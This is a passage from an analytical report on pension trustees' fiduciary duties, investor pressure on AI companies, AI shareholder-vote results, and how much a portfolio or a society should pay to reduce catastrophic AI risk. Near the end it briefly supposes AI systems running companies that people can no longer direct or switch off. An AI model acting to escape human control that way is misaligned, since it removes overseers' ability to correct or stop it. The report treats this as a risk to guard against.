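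A model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes draft bills for conservative state legislators, would leave less room for argument. Rissman quotes its definition of a "material" risk, which excludes risks that primarily relate to events that are "systemic, general, or not investment-specific in nature". Under such a law, state pension trustees could consider the risk that a bank's shares would collapse, but might have to disregard the risk that the bank would bring down the rest of the market. The definition would all but rule out universal-owner theory and would stop trustees from considering one of the largest threats to their members' money.

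Some states have tried to punish financial firms for avoiding fossil fuels, and the duty of loyalty has helped defeat one of these laws. Oklahoma ordered state bodies to stop using firms it judged to be boycotting energy companies. Those firms managed more than 60 percent of the assets of the state's retirement system for public employees. In April 2026 the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled that the law was unconstitutional as applied to the system, because the state constitution requires the system to act solely for its members.

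Texas has a similar law, which a federal district court blocked in February 2026 on free speech and due process grounds. In May an appeals court suspended that order, so Texas can enforce the law while the case continues. Given the Oklahoma ruling, fund managers now face different rules in the two neighbouring states.

### Whether public pension funds are different

ERISA does not cover state and city pension funds, but American courts tend to apply its exclusive benefit rule to them. Fisch and Schwartz, in *The Singular Role of Public Pension Funds in Corporate Governance*, argue that this is a mistake. They accept that a mutual fund's managers should maximise its value, because its investors gain or lose as that value changes. But a retired teacher with a public pension usually receives a fixed amount however well the fund performs. If the fund's investments do badly, the government can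 raise contributions from current workers or use more tax revenue.

Fisch and Schwartz conclude that a public fund should count as a principal with its own aims, set by legislators, elected officials and fund boards. Managers would owe their duties to the fund and could balance the interests of members, taxpayers and local communities. Courts would defer to managers' good-faith decisions. In a summary of the article, they trace the present rule to the 1950s, when financial firms lobbied for the business of public funds that had mostly bought government bonds.

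On this view, trustees of a state fund could vote to protect the fishing villages in the earlier chemical plant example even if the fund lost money, and they would no longer need to make strained claims about long-term returns. But they would be serving the public's values, whereas the aim of universal-owner theory is strictly financial. That public is also limited to one state or city, so a farmer abroad would still have no claim on the trustees.

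The proposal is dangerous because many public funds do not have enough money to cover the pensions they have promised, and a politician who spends a fund's returns on a popular cause may be out of office by the time taxpayers have to make up the shortfall. If a city cannot pay, its pensioners may suffer too. Fisch and Schwartz rely on voters to punish bad decisions. They also accept that voters may choose aims that environmentalists dislike, and they want states that restrict ESG investing to do so openly through legislation.

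Courts have usually rejected challenges to public funds' decisions without changing the ordinary fiduciary rule. Law360's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc., et al* reports that a New York City pension fund escaped a proposed class action over its decision to sell nearly $4 billion of fossil fuel shares. In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), a case about a private plan, the US Supreme Court held that retirees with fixed pensions could not sue over alleged mismanagement because they would receive the same payments whether they won or lost. Where pensions are fixed, a duty may therefore be hard to enforce even if it exists, whether members complain that trustees did too much or too little about systemic risk.

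### What directors owe to diversified shareholders

James McRitchie, a shareholder in Facebook's owner, Meta, tried to make universal-owner theory binding on company directors. He sued Meta's directors, including its founder Mark Zuckerberg, in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies. He argued that most of Meta's shareholders also own a broad range of other companies. He claimed that the directors had breached their fiduciary duties by pursuing Meta's profits without regard to the harm its platforms did to society, which he said had damaged the economy and so reduced the value of those shareholders' portfolios. He also argued that Zuckerberg had a conflict of interest, because most of Zuckerberg's wealth was in Meta and he gained from profits that cost diversified investors money elsewhere.

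In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the claim. He had to assume at that stage that McRitchie's factual allegations were true, so he ruled only on the law. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. McRitchie argued that "shareholders" meant investors with diversified portfolios, but Laster held that it means owners of shares in the company the directors serve. Directors must try to increase the company's long-term value for the benefit of those owners, and need not sacrifice that value to protect the owners' other investments.

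Laster found the single-firm view throughout existing Delaware law, though judges had rarely needed to state it. For example, if a director of one company owns a large stake in a competitor, courts see a conflict of interest because she may favour the competitor. On McRitchie's theory, diversified shareholders' stakes in competitors would be a reason for directors to favour those competitors. Laster thought a trial court should not make so large a change by reinterpreting an old duty.

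A company can become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of other people. Rissman, who co-founded the organisation Rights CoLab, knows of only two listed companies that have converted, Veeva Systems and United Therapeutics, and none since 2021. In 2021, campaigners filed fifteen shareholder resolutions asking companies to convert, and most won only 2 or 3 percent of the vote.

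Rissman expects the two kinds of fiduciary, pension trustees and company directors, to come into conflict. He imagines a trustee who concludes that a company's low wages and pollution will cost her fund more in its other investments than it could lose on the company's shares. Out of prudence, she demands a change, but the directors refuse because it would lower the value of their company. Both sides are doing their duty, and the trustee responds by voting to remove the directors.

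The law permits both of them to do this, so the conflict is mainly political. But even if the trustee wins the vote, she may not get what she wants, because the new directors would owe the company the same duty as the old ones did. If they openly put her other investments first, they would face the kind of lawsuit Kahan and Rock described.

### Limits on acting together

A single fund rarely has enough votes to change a large company, and funds that act together may face challenges under competition law. In *Texas v. BlackRock*, filed in November 2024, Texas and ten other states allege that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street used their stakes in competing coal companies, and their membership of climate groups, to push the companies to produce less coal. The states say this raised the price of coal and electricity. The managers deny it and say they held the shares as passive investors.

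American law lets investors buy shares "solely for investment" without the usual antitrust scrutiny, provided they do not use the shares to reduce competition. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the states' claims to proceed. The ruling shows that an investor can't rely on the exemption if it uses its votes to hold down an industry's output. It doesn't establish that the managers did anything wrong, because the judge had to accept the states' allegations as true at that stage. Condon's imagined campaign would risk losing the exemption, since ExxonMobil and Chevron are competitors.

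Measures that don't change output, such as repairing leaking pipes, carry much less legal risk. Funds can reduce the risk further by deciding their votes separately or by asking a government to make the rule.

Securities regulation also discourages large asset managers from pressing companies too hard. An investor with more than 5 percent of an American company must disclose its stake, but can use a short form, Schedule 13G, if it does not try to influence control of the company. In February 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission warned that investors could lose the right to use this form by pressuring a company's management, for instance by making support for directors depend on a change of policy. Rissman writes that, as a result, BlackRock and State Street do not engage forcefully with American companies. Managers with stakes below 5 percent can still do so, but they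 have fewer votes.

### Claims and authorities

| Claim | Best authority | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American plan fiduciaries may consider climate change if it affects risk and return | Labor Department rule of 2022 | In force; replacement proposed in November 2026 |
| Trustees must consider financially material shared risks | Freshfields (2021) | Legal opinion; British rules required large schemes to assess climate risk |
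| Trustees must work to reduce shared risks | No ruling in the cases above | Canadian and American suits over climate risk were active in 2026, but concern the funds' own exposure |
| Trustees may not use pension money or votes for other aims | *Cowan v Scargill*; *Spence v. American Airlines* | Decided; no damages in *Spence*, but a permanent injunction |
| Charity trustees may avoid investments that conflict with their purposes | *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* | Approved in 2022 |
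| Public pension funds may serve wider public aims | Fisch and Schwartz | Academic proposal; courts still apply the ordinary rule |
| Directors must protect shareholders' other holdings | *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* | Rejected in 2024 |
| Large managers broke competition law by pressing coal companies to cut output | *Texas v. BlackRock* | Unproven; judge let most claims proceed in August 2025 |

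## Whether large investors can change what companies do

Trustees can't owe their members a duty to run a campaign that has no chance of working. A duty to reduce systemic risk therefore depends on how much power large investors have over companies, and on whether the firms that cast most of the votes want to use that power. The best evidence comes from climate change, on which investors have campaigned for years. The evidence on AI is newer and consists mostly of votes that the campaigners lost.

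### Evidence from climate campaigns

In *The Big Three and corporate carbon emissions around the world*, Azar, Duro and colleagues (2021) gathered data on the companies that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street had approached. The three managers concentrated on large companies with high carbon emissions in which they held significant stakes. Companies in which they owned a larger stake also tended to have lower emissions afterwards.

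Successful pressure would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. Index funds buy whatever is in the index, so their managers can't have picked companies that were about to cut emissions. But managers choose which companies to talk to, and large polluters also face pressure from governments, campaigners and customers. Some of the decline may not have helped the climate if companies sold polluting plants to private owners that kept running them.

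An experiment can separate an investor's influence from these other pressures. *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024) describes one run with an index provider, a firm that compiles the indices that index funds follow. The provider had designed its climate indices to exclude companies without a science-based target, which is a goal for cutting emissions that has been checked by an outside organisation. The researchers randomly chose 300 of the 1,227 companies in the indices that had no such target. The provider's chief executive then wrote to the chairs of those 300 boards to remind them of the exclusion rule, which was already public.

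An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Climate Engagement* (2024), reported that 21.0 percent of the companies that received the letter had committed to a target after a year, compared with 15.7 percent of the rest. Within two years, the letter had raised the share of companies with a target or a commitment by 6.4 percentage points, or about 19 of the 300. The letter went to companies chosen at random, so this is good evidence that it caused the difference.

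Kölbel and Heeb also found that the letter reduced companies' reported emissions by about 18 percent after four years. This estimate is harder to accept, because if only those 19 companies had changed their plans, the average company's emissions could have fallen by no more than 6.4 percent, even if the 19 had eliminated theirs. The letter may also have influenced companies that would have set a target anyway, or that never set one. But part of the result could come from chance or from changes in how companies report emissions.

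Companies responded even though little money was at stake. In a 2025 presentation, Heeb and Kölbel said the exchange-traded funds following the indices held about $100 million, an average of at most about $80,000 for each of the 1,227 companies. Institutions with more than $1 trillion in assets also license the indices, so a chair may have worried about the company's reputation or what larger investors would do next.

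The experiment detected no effect on the companies' market value, which suggests that the provider's request was fairly cheap to meet. The result supports the kind of inexpensive step that Gosling recommends, but it doesn't show that investors could make ExxonMobil accept the 20 percent fall in its share price that Condon imagined. Because all 1,227 companies faced the same exclusion rule, the experiment measures the effect of a reminder, not of the rule itself.

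### What a manager gains from trying

Writing to a company costs an asset manager little, but a long campaign requires analysts and lawyers, whom the manager must pay out of its fees. In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue that index managers keep only a tiny part of any gain they produce for their clients. They expect managers to spend too little on stewardship as a result, and to defer too readily to executives.

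Suppose an index manager's funds own 8 percent of a company, and a $300,000 campaign would raise the company's value by $1 billion. The funds would gain $80 million. At a fee of 0.05 percent a year, the manager would collect an extra $40,000 a year, so it would need seven and a half years to recover the cost of the campaign. Competing index funds own the same company and would gain just as much per share without spending anything, so the campaign would give savers no reason to switch to the manager that paid for it.

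The incentive is larger when the danger threatens the whole market. If a manager with $10 trillion in its funds prevented a loss of 0.1 percent, it would save its clients $10 billion and keep $5 million a year in fees that it would otherwise lose. That would pay for much stewardship, but the manager would have to believe that its own efforts had prevented the loss. Pension funds keep the whole gain for their members but rarely have enough votes to act alone.

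The largest managers have also become less willing to support campaigns. BlackRock backed 47 percent of shareholder proposals on environmental and social matters in 2021 and about 4 percent in 2024. In January 2025 it left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a climate coalition that Vanguard had left two years earlier. According to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026), major fund firms have given less and less support to many resolutions on climate change, workforce diversity and executive pay.

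BlackRock has said that many of the newer proposals asked too much of companies or had little economic merit. Political pressure probably also contributed to the retreat, and the Texas antitrust suit has since given managers another reason to pull back. Azar, Duro and colleagues published their study before most of that retreat, so it may overstate how much the same three managers influence companies now.

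### Votes on AI

Most of the AI proposals that shareholders have voted on are requests for a company report. At Meta's meeting in May 2026, a proposal for a report on how the company oversees its use of data for AI won 10.2 percent of the vote, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). A proposal for an assessment of the data-protection risks of Meta's chatbots won 6.6 percent. The most successful shareholder proposal, for an annual vote on executive pay, won 27 percent.

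Mark Zuckerberg could have defeated all of these proposals alone. Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each, while its Class B shares, nearly all of which are his, carry ten. Assuming all the Class B shares were voted, they supplied about 69 percent of the votes on the AI proposals.

The blog post *Meta AGM Results* estimates that, without Zuckerberg's votes, the data report proposal would have won 32.9 percent of the vote and the chatbot assessment proposal 21.3 percent, so both would still have failed.

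Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a similar share structure. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7 percent of the votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. A proposal to give every share one vote failed with 31.1 percent support overall, although the analysis estimates that about 96 percent of the votes from outside the founders' class of shares supported it.

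Support for AI proposals was also low at Microsoft, which has no super-voting shares. There, 13.4 percent of votes favoured a report on the company's use of data for AI (Microsoft, 2025).

| Meeting | Subject of the proposal | Support | Estimate without super-voting shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, May 2026 | Oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Data protection and chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
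| Alphabet, June 2026 | Oversight of AI data use | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Oversight of AI data use | 13.4% | Not applicable |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% | Not applicable |
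| Microsoft, December 2025 | Censorship by generative AI | 0.7% | Not applicable |

Super-voting shares limit support at Meta and Alphabet, but they don't explain why most other shareholders also voted no. Support isn't clearly growing either. The proposal on AI data use won 12.3 percent at Alphabet in 2025 and almost the same a year later.

Amazon's record is similar. A proposal for a report on AI data use received 10.8 percent support, according to PRI, the investor network that runs the Principles for Responsible Investment. In 2026 Amazon's shareholders rejected every outside proposal, including one on workers' input into AI, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). Some proposals never reach a vote, such as a request that Amazon report on whether its sales of AI match its own responsible-AI policy, which is marked "omitted" in PRI's database.

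Shareholders have sometimes given more support to proposals about a specific harm. In 2025, 23.2 percent of shareholder votes at Amazon favoured a proposal for a report on how the company would meet its climate commitments as AI data centres used more energy, according to ICCR (2025), a coalition of mostly religious investors. Two human-rights proposals at Microsoft won 27.5 and 26.3 percent. GeekWire noted that they followed protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology.

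Both subjects are on the ballot again at Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) explains that one proposal concerns whether customers, such as armed forces, are using Microsoft's AI and cloud services to violate human rights.

None of these proposals asked a company to reduce catastrophic AI risk, so the results are weak evidence of how investors would vote on one that did. Shareholders might support a stronger request if they thought the danger was greater. They might also think that directors and engineers understand the danger better than they do.

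A shareholder proposal can influence a company without winning if the board makes a change to persuade investors that the proposal is unnecessary. At Alphabet, though, a proposal to put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter probably had little to do with the company's creation of a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. Alphabet cited the new committee when opposing the proposal, but it had agreed to create such a committee earlier that year, when it settled a lawsuit that pension funds had brought over its antitrust record.

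### Reaching Anthropic and OpenAI

Until November 2026, index funds could not buy shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, two leading developers of advanced AI, on a stock exchange. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold shares at $83 each, and they closed their first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's public shareholders have very little control over the company because they can't outvote its founders or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to help protect its public mission. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes, although they own only about a tenth of the company. Another special share lets the trust elect four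 of the seven directors.

Index funds will have to buy Anthropic's shares if it joins their indices. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate from the analytics firm Intropic that, by the end of the year, index-tracking funds will buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer. That would be about 294 million shares, or roughly 2 percent of the company.

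OpenAI is still private, so most index funds can invest in it only through listed companies that own part of it, such as Microsoft. It may list in 2027, and it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

AI developers' need for money could give some investors more influence than votes do. The Tech Portal reports that at the end of September, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments but had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The November share sale and a private placement brought in about $107 billion more, and revenue will cover some of the difference. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has said that the company would also like to borrow at some point, and lenders can ask for conditions that shareholders cannot impose.

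Investors had little bargaining power in November because Anthropic could sell all the shares it offered at a price above its initial range. Buyers in the private placement included Nvidia, Broadcom, Alphabet and Microsoft, which sell chips or computing services to AI developers. These companies gain when developers expand, so they have less reason than a pension fund to demand restraint.

### How investors see their own role

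For the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), Oxford University researchers asked investors what aims and actions they could pursue on AI, and what would help them. The researchers held six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries and carried out 60 interviews. They believe that people who work on AI governance have paid too little attention to investors.

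Most roundtable participants worked in stewardship teams that deal with listed shares. They know what is practical in a vote or a meeting with a board, but they also have a professional interest in stewardship. Interviews with them can show what investors believe they could achieve, but testing whether companies respond would require evidence from the companies. The focus on listed shares also makes the participants' views more relevant to Meta and Alphabet than to OpenAI.

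The pension manager Railpen has already drawn up a plan in *Achieving effective AI governance* (2025), written with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability. Railpen manages more than £34 billion for over 350,000 members of British pension schemes, mainly railway workers and pensioners. It calls itself a universal owner, with a duty to understand and act on developments that could affect the stability of the whole economy.

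Railpen's framework has four parts: governance, strategy, risk management and public reporting. An investor would first work out which of its holdings AI affects most. It would then ask those companies, for example, who on the board oversees AI, how they identify harm to people outside the company, and what they disclose.

Much of this would make sense to an investor who had never heard of universal ownership. Railpen's examples of financial damage include a 9 percent one-day fall in Google's share price after its Bard chatbot made a factual error, and a €15 million fine for OpenAI over its use of personal data. The Bard error would have mattered far more to a shareholder with all her savings in Google than it did to Railpen.

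The framework concentrates on short- and medium-term risks because Railpen considers the long-term ones "virtually unknown". Railpen promises to keep watching longer-term developments, but the framework gives a trustee little help with catastrophic AI risk. A company could have a well-run AI committee, publish everything Railpen asks for, and still build a system that nobody can control. Railpen accepts that improving its own approach won't be enough, and it encourages other investors to consider lobbying for regulation.

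### Choosing a tool

Voting costs investors little, and they can use it to remove directors at a company without a controlling founder. But shareholder proposals may soon become harder to file. Reuters reports that in September 2026 Securities and Exchange Commission chair Paul Atkins proposed ending the agency's oversight of them and leaving the matter to state officials. Microsoft agreed to keep its existing eligibility thresholds for another year after a request from Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group that had filed the most successful of the AI proposals at Alphabet.

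Investors can ask a company detailed questions in private talks without a public fight. How seriously the company takes these investors depends partly on what they can do if it refuses their requests. The index provider in Kölbel and Heeb's experiment could remove a company from its climate indices. An index fund that owns Meta can't sell while Meta stays in the index, and it can't win a vote against Zuckerberg, so it has to rely on persuasion.

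Selling shares passes them to another owner without taking money out of the company. It hurts the company only if so many investors stay away that the company must accept a lower price for new shares. According to IPE, a publication for pension investors, Heeb and Kölbel place their experiment among research supporting engagement over divestment. A fund that sells also loses its vote and remains exposed to any catastrophe that would hurt the rest of its portfolio.

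Conditions on new money have more force because the company accepts them in a contract. Suppose an AI developer wants to borrow $50 billion, and its lenders offer to cut the interest rate by half a percentage point if it lets independent inspectors check its security. The offer is worth $250 million a year, so the developer will probably accept if the inspections cost it less than that. Pension trustees among the lenders would have to show that the condition made their members better off by at least as much as the interest they gave up. The plan also fails if another lender offers the lower rate without the condition, and lenders who agree with each other to insist on the condition may face a challenge under competition law.

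Regulation avoids some of these difficulties because it can also bind founder-controlled and private companies. Neither the study of the three managers nor the index provider's experiment measured whether investors' lobbying changes laws, and Gordon doubts that fund managers have much influence over politicians. But investors with hardly any votes can still lobby. A pension fund that owns a tiny fraction of Anthropic through an index can respond to a government consultation on AI safety, and any law that followed could apply to OpenAI even if OpenAI never went public.

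## What catastrophic AI risk is worth to a portfolio and to humanity

Writers on universal ownership have mostly focused on climate change. In *Financing Our Final Hour*, Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) apply the theory to global catastrophes in general, by which they mean anything from the death of 10 to 25 percent of the world's population to human extinction. Besides climate change, they consider nuclear war, engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, advanced AI and asteroid strikes.

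Kemp and colleagues, including Quigley, give six reasons for investors to act on catastrophic risks and present two of them as new. One is universal ownership. The other is that the founders of many universities, churches and endowments meant them to last for ever, so the people who run them have a special obligation to guard against anything that could destroy them. Both reasons apply to particular kinds of investor, whatever the danger. A pension fund that owns a slice of the whole economy would lose from a pandemic much as it would from a war, so universal-owner theory fits any risk large enough to damage the economy as a whole. But the group is cautious about the theory. They think the ethical case applies to every investor and every catastrophe, but they call the universal-ownership case "even more unclear" than the cases from profit and legal duty. Investors have rarely used the universal-ownership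 case in public.

They are more selective about which risks suit an investor campaign. A campaign works best when there is an obvious culprit, a better place to put the money, an organisation to run it and leverage over the companies. Climate change meets all four conditions. Nuclear weapons have obvious makers but no profitable alternative, and asteroid strikes have no culprit. They rate AI in the middle because the companies that do the most dangerous work may also do much of the useful work and the safety research. An investor can replace oil shares with a wind farm, but selling Alphabet shares to avoid the risks of its AI also means giving up a stake in Google DeepMind's safety research.

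For technologies like this, Kemp and colleagues recommend that investors talk to companies before confronting them. Investors would keep one watchlist of companies that might develop something harmful and another of customers likely to misuse it. They would then agree on guidelines with the companies, such as publishing all contracts in sensitive areas and holding board sessions on misuse, and put more pressure on those that refused. The plan targets misuse and, like Railpen's framework, does little about loss of control.

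The chapter ends with a pledge for all institutional investors not to contribute to global risk through their investments, and a second pledge for universal owners to also use their investments to protect the world from it. An index fund would struggle to keep the first pledge because it has to own the AI developers in its index. The theory gives a fund a financial reason to keep the second only if protecting the world saves the fund more than it costs. For AI, the cost depends heavily on how much of the portfolio is in AI companies.

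### Owning the companies that create the risk

Oil companies are a small part of the market, and AI companies are a much larger part. A 1 percent fall in Exxon's value would have taken about 0.006 percent off a Russell 3000 index fund, based on Exxon's weight in 2021. According to Lider's *Veliki mirovinski fondovi smanjuju izloženost američkim dionicama*, large companies linked to AI made up more than a third of the S&P 500 in October 2026. If they all fell by 1 percent, an S&P 500 index fund would lose about 0.35 percent, nearly 60 times as much as from the fall in Exxon. Dünya's *Dev fonlar ABD hisselerini azaltıyor* uses a narrower count, in which the seven largest technology companies made up about 30 percent of the index at the end of July.

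Funds also share in the profits from AI. Developers and chipmakers may grow very fast, and other companies in the portfolio may become more productive by using their products. A measure that slows AI could therefore reduce a fund's returns from both the developers and their customers. Condon's condition still applies, but the fund has a much bigger stake in the companies that would have to act.

American public pension funds have less exposure to AI companies than an S&P 500 fund because they also own bonds, property and foreign shares. Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (July 2026) estimated that 8 to 10 percent of their assets were in AI companies and called this "likely an undercount", since funds disclose little about private equity and externally managed shares. The institute's later analysis put the holdings at $578.1 billion to $706.6 billion, or 9 to 11 percent of the $6.42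 trillion that state and local funds held at the end of June, according to UA.News' *Пенсійні фонди мають до $706,6 млрд в акціях ШІ*. Even this may miss some of the exposure, because AI also affects private loans, real estate, infrastructure and bonds, as Benham and MacLellan point out in *AI Exposure Is a Total Portfolio Question*. A fund that owns no technology shares may still have lent money to a company that builds data centres.

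A large position can lose value quickly. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 percent between their record close on 6 October and 20 November, during which time Jensen Huang suddenly resigned as chief executive. They recovered part of the loss after the board reinstated him. UA.News reports that CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, owned about 46 million Nvidia shares at the end of June. That holding would have been worth about $11 billion at the October peak and $5.8 billion at the November low.

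The Pensions Regulator, which supervises workplace pensions in the United Kingdom, published guidance on this danger in October 2026. Trustees should identify direct and indirect AI exposure across the whole portfolio and test it against a "severe but plausible downturn in AI-related assets", according to A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2026). They should also review whether index funds are becoming more concentrated as AI companies gain value, but the guidance doesn't tell them to sell any holdings. Such a downturn could start if businesses adopt AI more slowly than investors hope, governments regulate it more tightly, or companies build more capacity than customers want, according to Arab 48's *بريطانيا تطالب بفحص محافظ التقاعد الاستثمارية* (2026).

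In all three scenarios, share prices fall but life otherwise goes on, so these tests don't cover a catastrophe. They could even lead trustees to treat a precaution as a risk. If a government made developers slow down to prevent a disaster, trustees would record the law as tighter regulation and count its cost to the portfolio, but not the lives it might save.

Funds can limit their losses from a fall in prices in the usual way, by holding less of the assets at risk. Lider reports that the People's Pension, a British scheme, has cut American shares to 49 percent of its main global share portfolio, from 53 percent at the end of 2025. The scheme will lose less if American AI companies disappoint investors, but the change would not protect its members from an AI catastrophe that killed most of them.

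### Two thresholds for one safety measure

Suppose a safety measure would cost AI companies 1 percent of their value, and these companies make up 35 percent of a fund's portfolio. The measure would then cost the fund 0.35 percent of its value. Suppose too that the measure guards against a catastrophe that would kill everyone and make every asset worthless. These assumptions are illustrative, since nobody knows what a real measure would cost or achieve.

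If the fund counts only returns, cutting the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of the portfolio. The fund should then support the measure if it cuts the chance by more than 0.35 percentage points, or about 1 in 286.

The answer changes if the fund also counts its members' lives. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they design safety policies. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares this with average consumption of about $56,000 a year and finds that an average American's remaining life is worth around 180 years of consumption. If each member's share of the portfolio equals one year's consumption, a member loses the equivalent of 181 years' consumption in a catastrophe, 180 for their life and one for their share. The measure costs each member 0.35 percent of one year's consumption, or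 $196. The fund should therefore support the measure if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.002 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 50,000.

Suppose AI companies make up a fraction *w* of the portfolio, a measure lowers their value by a fraction *c*, and a member's life is worth *L* times her share of the portfolio. The fund should support the measure if it cuts the risk by more than *w* × *c* ÷ (1 + *L*). If the fund counts only returns, *L* is zero. The table holds *c* at 1 percent and *L* at 180.

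| Portfolio | AI companies' share | Cost of the measure | Threshold if only returns count | Threshold if members' lives count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index fund | 35% | 0.35% | 0.35 points | 0.0019 points |
| American public pension fund | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10 points | 0.0006 points |
| Savings held entirely in AI companies | 100% | 1.00% | 1.00 point | 0.0055 points |

With an ordinary externality, a diversified owner has more reason to act than other shareholders because it bears more of the harm. In a total catastrophe, everyone loses everything, so the diversified owner differs from other shareholders only in paying less for the precaution. Kemp (2021) made a similar point about companies, none of which could survive a large enough disaster. A fund with no AI holdings would pay nothing in this example and should support any measure that reduces the risk at all.

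The second threshold counts only the members' own lives, so it doesn't require any concern for strangers. Trustees who count only returns would vote against any measure that would cut the risk by between 0.002 and 0.35 points, even though their members should want it. American law pushes trustees of private plans towards the first threshold, because the benefits they must protect are financial. Kemp and colleagues argue that investors' responsibilities should extend beyond money when people's other pressing interests are at stake. Protection from death is an obvious candidate, but their argument is about what the duty ought to be.

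If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, a measure that costs the index fund 0.35 percent of its value must remove more than a third of the risk to be justified by returns alone. On the same basis, the fund should reject any measure that lowers the value of AI companies by more than about 2.9 percent, even if it would eliminate the risk. But a member who values her life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than her entire share of the portfolio.

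As with oil, other producers could offset some of the reduction in risk. If developers not covered by the measure take over the dangerous work and cancel half of the reduction, the measure would have to reduce risk by twice as much before that offset to pass either test.

### What share prices leave out

Share prices can reflect the risk of an ordinary crash, but they can continue to misstate the risk of extinction because investors who understand it have less reason than usual to trade on what they know. Protection against a crash pays out if the crash happens, whereas no one could collect after extinction. A trader who thinks the risk is 10 percent when the market assumes 1 percent could bet on a fall in share prices, but she would make money only if other investors adopted her view before the catastrophe.

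Forecasting websites have the same difficulty. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that in February 2025 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the average chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9 percent, and attributed about 8 of those 9 percentage points to AI. They quote a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because "points won't matter if everybody dies".

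Even a share price that fully reflected the risk would leave out most of the loss, because no portfolio includes people's lives. A share is worth what its owner can expect to receive from it, so a 1 percent chance that all companies disappear should lower share prices by roughly 1 percent. In the example, a member stands to lose the equivalent of 181 years' consumption, only one of which is in the fund. The portfolio share of harm would therefore be less than 0.6 percent, even though the portfolio would lose all its value.

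Catastrophes short of extinction leave survivors who can trade, so prices capture more of the damage. Suppose an AI disaster kills a tenth of the population and destroys 60 percent of the portfolio's value. The index fund's threshold is 0.58 points if only returns count and about 0.019 points if lives count. The first is about 31 times the second, compared with 181 times for extinction.

Share prices might not reflect a lasting loss of human control at all. If AI systems ran most companies and people could no longer direct the systems or switch them off, the companies might still be very profitable. A fund could then report excellent returns during an outcome that a policy on catastrophic AI risk is meant to prevent.

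### How much a society should spend

Jones asks how much of its income a society should give up to make an AI catastrophe less likely. He was prompted by the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP, largely because people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. In his model, people choose between consuming their income now and spending some of it to lower a single risk of extinction at the end of the period. They should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good as it would if they consumed it. That condition gives an equation:

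*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income to spend, *δ* is the risk, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and *v* is the value of future life in years of consumption. Jones first tries deliberately low numbers. If *η* is 0.01, *δ* is 1 percent and *v* is 180, their product is 1.8 percent, so society should spend roughly 1.8 percent of GDP.

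The full calculation depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk, and Jones assumes that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that part. He discounts the future at about 1 percent a year and places no value on people not yet born. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

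The table gives his results when he changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
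| Twenty years to prepare | 10.2% |
| Society also values future people, in number equal to those alive today | 29.5% |

Society should spend less than in the baseline if spending does little to reduce the risk. It should also spend less if spending is very effective, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the possible reduction.

Under some conditions, the right amount to spend on reducing AI risk is zero. In the baseline, where the risk is 1 percent, the first dollar buys about $3 of expected benefit by Jones's approximation. If the risk were 0.1 percent, that dollar would buy only 30 cents of benefit and would not be worth spending. The right amount would also be zero if the risk were 1 percent but spending could remove only a tenth of it. So a person can take the danger seriously and still oppose the spending if she thinks nobody knows how to reduce it.

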